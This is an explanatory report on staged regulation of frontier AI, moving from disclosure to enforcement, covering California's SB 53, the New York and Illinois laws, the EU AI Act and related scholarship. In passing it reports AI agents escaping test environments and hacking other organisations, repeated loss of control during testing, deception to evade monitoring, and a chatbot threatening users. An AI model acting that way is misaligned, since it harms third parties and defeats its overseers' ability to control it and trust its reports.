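# AI regulation that starts with disclosure and moves to enforcement: design options and precedents

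## What it means to start with disclosure and add enforcement later

Under staged regulation of frontier AI, government first requires frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report on the safety of those models. It gains the power to restrict the models later, once it knows more about the risks. In the disclosure stage, a developer must publish or report information such as its safety practices, test results and serious incidents, but needs no permission to build or release anything. In the enforcement stage, government can require particular safety measures, or restrict, suspend or withdraw a model. A trigger, which can be an event, a measurement or an official finding, moves the regime from disclosure to enforcement.

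Since 2025, US lawmakers and some AI companies have proposed versions of this approach. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed California's law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The pattern is much older than AI. US drug law, for instance, moved between 1906 and 1962 from rules about labels to government approval before sale.

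### The parts of a staged regime

A law that starts with disclosure and adds enforcement later must specify what information the government collects, what triggers enforcement, who decides that the trigger has been met, what powers that body then gains, and how the regime returns to disclosure alone.

A hypothetical statute might require developers to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to send the results to a federal agency. The test results are the information. The trigger could be a certain test score, the first attack that someone carries out with a model's help, or a formal finding by the agency that the risk has become serious. A score is quick to read, but it is only as reliable as the test. An attack would settle most arguments, but only after the harm was done. A finding leaves room for judgement and also for lobbying. The decision could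 rest with the agency, a court, the legislature or an independent verifier, meaning an outside body that checks developers' safety claims. The power could be anything from a fine to an order to withdraw the model. To provide a way back, the order might lapse after ninety days unless the agency renewed it, or end when the developer fixed the fault. Without a way back, controls imposed after a false alarm could become permanent.

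A coverage threshold, which is separate from a trigger, determines which companies the law applies to. Most AI laws base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) showed how quickly such a measure becomes outdated. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base coverage on a company's annual spending on AI research or computing.

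The same difficulty is worse for triggers, because a trigger has to track danger, while a coverage threshold only has to cover the right few companies. In mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan still found the nature of models' dangerous properties "murky and contested", and expected lawmakers to have trouble writing those properties into a statute.

### Who faces the escalation, and who authorises it

Regulators can escalate against one firm, one model or a whole industry. If a developer lies about its tests, the natural target is that developer. If an honest developer finds that its new model gives real help to weapon makers, the problem is the model, and the company's other products can stay on sale. If several companies find the same ability in their models, no single company is at fault, and the remedy is a rule for all of them. Each case calls for different evidence. Auditors can catch a false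 statement without learning much about what models can do, and a test of one model is only weak evidence about others.

The other distinction is whether enforcement requires a second statute. In built-in escalation, one statute contains the disclosure duties, the trigger and the enforcement powers. In legislative escalation, the first statute only requires disclosure, and the legislature must pass another to add enforcement. This leaves the larger decision to elected lawmakers who will know more by then, but it adds months or years, and the second statute may never pass. Built-in escalation is faster, but its drafters have to describe the danger and choose the powers in advance, even though they lacked the knowledge to do so when they decided to begin with disclosure.

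### The case for beginning with disclosure

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) sets out a plain version of the proposal. It would cover only the largest developers; the company suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each developer would write a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and models that act on their own against their developers' intentions. It would publish the framework with sensitive parts redacted, certify its compliance, and release a system card (a summary of tests, results and precautions) with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply.

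The proposal sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer with a weak framework would comply simply by following it. Anthropic defended this choice by arguing that methods for evaluating models go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would do more harm than good. Meanwhile, published frameworks and system cards could help policymakers judge whether they needed to go further. The plan would have required little change from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft, which all had such frameworks already, but a law would prevent them from quietly dropping those frameworks later.

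A group of academics reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked for their advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed a legal duty of reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It started from what an international panel of scientists had called the "evidence dilemma": measures adopted on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities jump. The report recommended policies that produce evidence. Major developers were disclosing little of it, with average scores in a 2024 index of openness of 31 percent for measures against risk and 15 percent for the effects of models once in use.

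Through incident reports, a regulator can learn of harms that nobody thought to list beforehand, and a developer has to report only when something goes wrong. Bommasani and colleagues advised starting with a narrow, well-defined set of reportable harms and widening it as reports came in. They also wanted more checking than Anthropic did. Their motto was "trust but verify", and they thought disclosure without outside assessment was often not enough to hold a company to account.

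*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offers some testimony from inside a company that early rules would aim at the wrong risks. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, Amodei wrote that under a fixed list of requirements, items that matter little can easily absorb 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the largest risks turn out not to be on the list. Correcting such a list is much harder for a legislature with a statute than for a company with its own policy. The 95 percent figure is illustrative, and it comes from a firm that the rules would bind, but the mechanism is plausible.

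A government that does not yet know the right rules could, however, start with general binding duties instead of disclosure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this approach, also assuming that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are young and regulators have limited expertise. Government would require, for example, that frontier systems be safe and secure, while regulators and third parties closely monitored how developers complied. Specific rules would follow as knowledge grew. This advice also assumes that a regulator can judge whether a company's practices are adequate before it can write detailed rules. If it can, starting with disclosure alone gives up protection without any benefit, but if it can't, a duty to be "safe" means little until someone can say what it requires.

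### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of the underlying problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", because companies have invested, customers depend on the product, and both resist change. A staged regime tries to address both problems by requiring disclosure, which provides knowledge earlier, and by including enforcement powers in the original statute, which makes later control easier. Legislative escalation, which leaves those powers to a later statute, addresses only the lack of early knowledge.

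Genus and Stirling complained in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect the remedies Collingridge proposed. He advised decision makers to keep several options open and to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct at low cost. In staged regulation, a way to lift restrictions therefore helps the regulator as well as industry, because an agency that can easily lift a restriction can justify imposing it on weaker evidence.

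The dilemma has also proved less crippling than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, cites civil aviation and nuclear power as cases where experts managed risks well without being able to calculate them fully. The facilities were few or highly standardised, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone disputed the need for strict safety. The article puts artificial intelligence in a less promising group of technologies, which are so diffuse that rules easily miss their target. Frontier AI shares features with both groups. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten US firms at the frontier, few enough for an agency to watch. But people use the models for almost anything, and once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it run), an order to withdraw the model will not recall the copies.

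### Responsive regulation

The best-known theory of escalating enforcement comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They argued that a regulator should fit its response to how a firm behaves. Punishing firms at once breeds resentment and loses the cooperation of those that would have complied anyway, but relying only on persuasion invites other firms to take advantage of the regulator.

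Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is an enforcement pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, the regulator persuades. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones, and at the narrow top it suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm starts to comply, the regulator returns to milder measures. This follows the tit-for-tat strategy in a repeated game, in which a player cooperates first, retaliates if the other cheats, and forgives if the other reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite added that persuasion works best when the firm knows the regulator can impose a severe sanction, even if it almost never does.

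A second pyramid in the same book ranks ways to regulate whole industries. It starts with self-regulation at the bottom, then moves up to "enforced self-regulation" and then direct command. Under enforced self-regulation, firms write their own rules and government approves and enforces them. Anthropic's 2025 proposal sits between the bottom two levels, because developers would write their own rules and face penalties for lying about them, but no official would have to approve the rules.

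The theory of the enforcement pyramid favours building escalation into the law. An agency that administers a law requiring only disclosure has no severe sanctions to escalate to, and a developer that ignores its advice on a dangerous model risks only that the legislature may one day act. But the theory fits frontier AI imperfectly, because regulators escalate in response to bad conduct, and a fully cooperative developer can still train a dangerous model by accident. Escalation also takes time, so a regulator that works up from persuasion to warnings to fines is relying on the early offences being small.

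### Amodei's change of position

Amodei, a supporter of legislative escalation, eventually decided that it was time to move from disclosure to enforcement. In 2023 and 2024, by his account, it was clear that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or escape control, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He therefore backed disclosure so that lawmakers could later use what it revealed to write narrower rules. As late as January 2026, he still held in *The Adolescence of Technology* that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" than then existed.

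By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had convinced him that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow soon. He now wanted rules like those for aviation safety, with mandatory testing and a government power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's June 2026 framework turned this into a legislative proposal.

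The trigger here was one executive's judgement about one company's model. Amodei cited no report produced under a disclosure law, although SB 53 was only five months old, which is hardly long enough to judge it. He also acknowledged that legislation is slow. Congress can take several years to act, and he judged policymakers' first steps to be at least a year behind the technology. He still favours acting in stages. He can imagine models that government would have to treat more like weapons-grade nuclear material, but he declines to write rules for them yet and wants the groundwork in place for a faster response. A faster response would be hard to achieve without some escalation built into the law.

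### Objections and replies

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against waiting for evidence before regulating AI and in favor of disclosure. It separates "process" regulation, which governs how developers do their work, from "substantive" regulation, which limits what they may do. In food law, requiring nutrition labels is process regulation and banning an ingredient is substantive regulation. The paper argues that scientific uncertainty can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. It lists fifteen measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, risk assessments and incident reports. By its count, the United States had only one of the fifteen in place in February 2025, a government AI safety institute.

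One worry is that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never issued a public report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it was lost. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. If a statute requires proof of harm before enforcement can begin, anyone who wants to prevent enforcement can do so by keeping the proof in dispute.

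Others think government should hold back until the evidence improves. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would leave existing law alone until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. They also criticise a 2024 article by seventeen researchers who wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy. Several of the seventeen later worked on the California report, which recommends many of the disclosures that Casper and colleagues want. The academic dispute has therefore narrowed, because both camps want government to collect the information and disagree only about how much of it should justify restrictions.

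Casado was speaking of AI regulation in general, but one could also object to disclosure rules on his grounds, that they burden developers over risks that may be imaginary. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers already produce most of the information for internal use. They also address the constitutional objection that government may not compel speech, noting that US courts are more likely to uphold disclosure requirements limited to "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. An incident report fits that description better than a company's opinion of its own catastrophic risks does.

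Some opponents fear that disclosure requirements will gradually lead to government control. Casper and colleagues answer that if disclosure leads to restrictions, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This argument works well when legislators add restrictions by passing a later law, but it is weaker when the original statute triggers them automatically, because lawmakers committed to them before seeing the information.

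If a bad test result can lead to enforcement, a developer has reason to test less or to write less down. Lawyers already advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in documents that a court might see. Bommasani and colleagues report low compliance even with some mandatory reporting schemes, such as the one for reactions to vaccines. As a partial remedy, they mention that US aviation authorities grant limited immunity from enforcement to encourage people to report incidents. A staged AI law could do something similar for prompt and honest reports, but it could not promise to leave a dangerous model on the market.

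The remaining objection is that disclosure, meant as a minimum, becomes the most that is required. Legislators pass a modest law, companies cite it as proof that the problem is being handled, and pressure for stronger rules fades. Critics call the result "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues describe American tobacco law as the precedent. From 1966, cigarette packs had to carry a mild one-line warning. Tobacco companies had lobbied for it while fighting stronger proposals, such as a South Dakota bill to require a skull and crossbones. The weaker federal rules then displaced tougher action by the states. To prevent a repeat, the California group suggests that government plan in advance how it will analyse disclosures and base decisions on them. Such a plan needs legal backing to be binding, and it would do little for a state that wanted stronger rules if Congress had already barred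 the state from making them.

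## California, New York and Illinois: disclosure laws and the pressure to go further

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the act was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that take the same approach. All three laws require developers to publish or report certain information and allow the attorney general to sue a large developer that fails to do so. None of them lets an official block a release or shut down a model, so California would need another statute to add those powers. In November 2026, a panel that Newsom had convened recommended adding them.

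### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

The final text, available on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with revenue below that threshold could train a frontier model and have little to publish.

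The law covers only "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is already public elsewhere and falls in a company's share price. It would also exclude a model that helped to commit thousands of small frauds, however large the total loss, unless the frauds amounted to a single incident.

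### What developers must publish

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, and the possibility that such a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It can change the framework, even to weaken its commitments, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

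SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but it sets no particular standards for their frameworks, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill. Each company decides what its framework says on each subject. Once the framework is published, however, failing to follow it is a violation, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the wording loose. If a company promises to halt a release at a certain test score, the state can penalise it for going ahead, but a promise to "take the score into account" is very hard to break.

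Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-related material, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

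A developer can publish the report on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object. The duty also applies only when a developer makes a model available for third parties to use, so it could run a powerful model internally for a year without publishing a report on it.

### What developers must tell the state

SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law does not prescribe how thorough the assessment must be.

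All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

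The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too.

The first three categories apply only after someone has suffered harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have nothing to report under the first category until the theft led to an injury. Legislators chose this deliberately. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis lists a late amendment that narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Only deception by a model is reportable as a near miss, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether the risk has materially increased. SB 53 starts with a narrow definition, as Bommasani and colleagues had advised, but it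 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to widen it later.

### Whistleblowers, penalties and the state's own reports

The whistleblower provisions matter because so much depends on what companies choose to reveal. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. A developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent such disclosures. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel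 and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. Employees in other jobs have only the general protections of California labour law.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report, makes a false statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million a year. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them. The clause provides only for monetary penalties, not for court orders to change how a company trains or tests its models.

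From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an anonymised, aggregated annual report on incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. These reports are the law's only provision for updating it, and the legislature decides whether to make any changes. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature acknowledges that "additional legislation may be needed" if models from smaller companies become dangerous.

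### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and said the legislature had agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the act with California's wording. IAPP's *The new frontier* (2026) calls this a rapid case of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states copy California. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

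The three laws use the same thresholds and the same four kinds of incident. Their main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, with the attorney general |
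| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First state report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

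In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't easily delay its report by prolonging an internal investigation. However, the shorter deadline doesn't apply to the many incidents that fall outside the shared definition.

New York also gave its supervising office the power to make rules, including rules that add reporting and publication requirements. The office could, for instance, require developers to report what they learned after an incident. This is a modest form of built-in escalation, because officials can expand disclosure requirements without new legislation, though they gain no authority over the models themselves.

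No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement. This registration requirement is less strict than a licence, because the statement mainly contains names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. In practice, registration lets the state know whom to contact and makes developers pay for their own supervision.

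In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the Illinois audit requirement as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

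The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and determine whether it has substantially complied with the act. The audit should expose a company that claims to run tests it does not run. It will reveal less about whether a company's tests are any good, because the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. The developer also chooses the auditor, as public companies choose their accountants.

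### The record so far

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but its effects are hard for outsiders to see. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law, and the first aggregate report is not due until January 2027. The published frameworks are weaker evidence of the law's effects, because the major developers had them before the law required them.

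*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most extensive guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It calls the law a critical first step but treats some basic questions as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It concludes that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the California report on which SB 53 drew and has since joined Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Their view that disclosure alone won't be enough is more persuasive because they have little interest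 in finding fault with the law.

California has also sued a frontier developer, but under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, whose experimental agents had escaped a testing environment in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public and of testing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. No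 court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta did not sue directly under SB 53, although it prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, which sounds close to some of what the complaint alleges, and its fines are larger. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation. It also wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and SB 53 provides for neither. A prosecutor can use SB 53 indirectly, because unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, including breaches of other statutes. A developer that breaks a disclosure law may therefore face remedies that the disclosure law does not provide.

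The case also casts doubt on how much the state was learning through SB 53. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The complaint says the full extent of the risk is still unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency, and it accuses the company of obstructing an inquiry in which Bonta had already issued a subpoena. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and it may have given the Office of Emergency Services information that the public can't see. Still, Bonta would have had less reason to issue a subpoena if he had been getting the information he needed through SB 53.

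### How California came to consider stronger controls

California's legislature approved enforcement powers before it settled for disclosure. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and build a means of shutting their models down, and would have clarified their liability for harm. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but said the bill risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener, as a compromise that replaced regulatory control with transparency.

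CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) records that, as part of the compromise, legislators removed a requirement for an outside evaluator from SB 53 before final passage, after adding it in July 2025. New York's bill lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) concluded that strict state bills had failed while those that mirrored industry practice had passed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". It noted that several companies had already warned that their models posed greater biological risks, or had found people using them for cyberattacks.

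The first new statutes dealt with the lack of outside checking. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verifiers to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or auditor, but both prepare for a later requirement, because a state can't sensibly mandate audits before it has qualified auditors.

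That month Newsom was also responding to incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and attacked other organisations. His executive order of 18 September told two state agencies to seek expert advice by 16 November on some of the measures he had rejected in 2024. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the questions included whether the law should put independent auditors inside laboratories, require outside verification of safety filings, and mandate an emergency "kill switch" that outsiders would test. The order also sped up the two new laws. The state must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete the main work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027.

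One of the order's questions was about SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident and how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes no bodily injury, and the damage may be far below $1 billion. In that case, the developer has no duty to report the break-in unless it concludes that the agent's behavior involved the deception covered by the fourth kind of incident in the definition.

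Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November 2026. Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman, all academics or former officials in technology policy, advised on them. Most of the proposals address gaps in SB 53. Developers now write their own safety standards. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical ones. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

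The shutdown power would move California beyond disclosure into enforcement. Developers would have to show that they could shut down a model in an emergency, and state officials could order them to do so. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. That use resembles the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. A bill would still have to define an emergency, name the official who decides, and set out how an order would end.

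Only months earlier, such a power had seemed politically unviable. CSIS's analysis, which runs to June 2026, found that the kill switch had lost support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included one. The summer's attacks changed that faster than any report under SB 53 did. The governor, like Amodei, changed position after events that became public outside the state's disclosure system.

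Two further proposals address weaknesses that SB 53's drafters had less reason to foresee. Under the first, the state could limit the use of AI to design new AI, which some experts fear could outpace people's ability to control it, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devoted to it. The panel also wanted California to license verifiers, revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise, and consider assigning verifiers to companies. Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told a state senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they could keep working with them. The Illinois law does not solve this problem, but if California assigned auditors, they would be less likely to lose their next contract over a critical report.

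None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028, almost eighteen months after the Hugging Face attack. An urgency clause would shorten the wait, and Newsom has raised the possibility of a special session. He leaves office in January 2027, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide whether to sign any ordinary bill.

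### Federal pressure on the state laws

Developers and state officials also have to consider whether these laws will survive. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. When a similar provision came up for the annual defence bill that November, 36 attorneys general of both parties opposed it in a letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). In December President Trump issued an executive order on AI policy that, according to CSIS, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would displace existing and future state rules.

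An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so this one relies on lawsuits and on states' fear of losing money. Neither threat stopped New York from finalising its law in March or Illinois from passing a stricter one in July. Lawmakers estimate that those two states and California make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). A developer would struggle to avoid all three, so their shared template already works somewhat like a national standard. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a draft federal bill closely tracked the template while proposing to preempt state rules.

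California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting system in place of their own. Illinois will do so only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. California and Illinois also bar their cities from regulating frontier developers' catastrophic risks, though they don't want Congress to impose a similar bar on states.

### The argument that compelled disclosure violates free speech

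US courts are relatively lenient towards purely factual disclosure requirements because of *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about advertising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California took a stricter view of a different kind of requirement. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made the companies express views on contested questions.

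SB 53 requires companies to disclose both plain facts, such as release dates, and accounts of catastrophic risk. A challenger could argue that the framework's ten required subjects force a company to discuss AI in the state's terms. California could reply that the company writes its own framework, chooses its own thresholds and need not reach any particular conclusion. Incident reports and internal-use summaries should be easier to defend because they go confidentially to an agency. Illinois takes a further legal risk by requiring developers to publish an outside auditor's criticism on their own websites.

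A successful challenge would not necessarily invalidate a whole law. SB 53 has a severability clause, so a court could strike down the requirement to publish risk assessments and leave the incident reporting and whistleblower protections in force. The proposed duties to test models and shut them down would be less exposed to this objection because they mainly govern a developer's conduct rather than its speech.

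## The European Union: documentation duties first, enforcement powers a year later

The European Union's AI Act, agreed in 2024, already contains the enforcement powers that California would need a second statute to add. Its duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained powers to demand documents, test models, require safety measures, have a model withdrawn from the European market and impose fines. Legislators fixed both dates in advance, so no incident or official finding was needed to trigger the powers. By early December 2026, the power to request information was the only one the Commission was publicly known to have used.

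### Duties for all models and for the most advanced ones

The Act applies to "providers", meaning companies that develop a general-purpose model and place it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

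In the European Commission's online text, *Article 53* gives every provider four duties. It must keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training. Only the summary has to be public. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless their models pose a "systemic risk".

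The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws. The Act has no revenue test, so a small company with a large enough model has the same duties as Google. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that much compute, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end.

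The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to a Commission question-and-answer document from early 2025, the criteria include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. Designation could therefore cover the kind of small but capable model that Ball and Ramakrishnan said a compute threshold would miss. It is also a modest form of built-in escalation, triggered by an official finding.

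Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate the risks. They must also protect the models against theft and misuse and report serious incidents without undue delay. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

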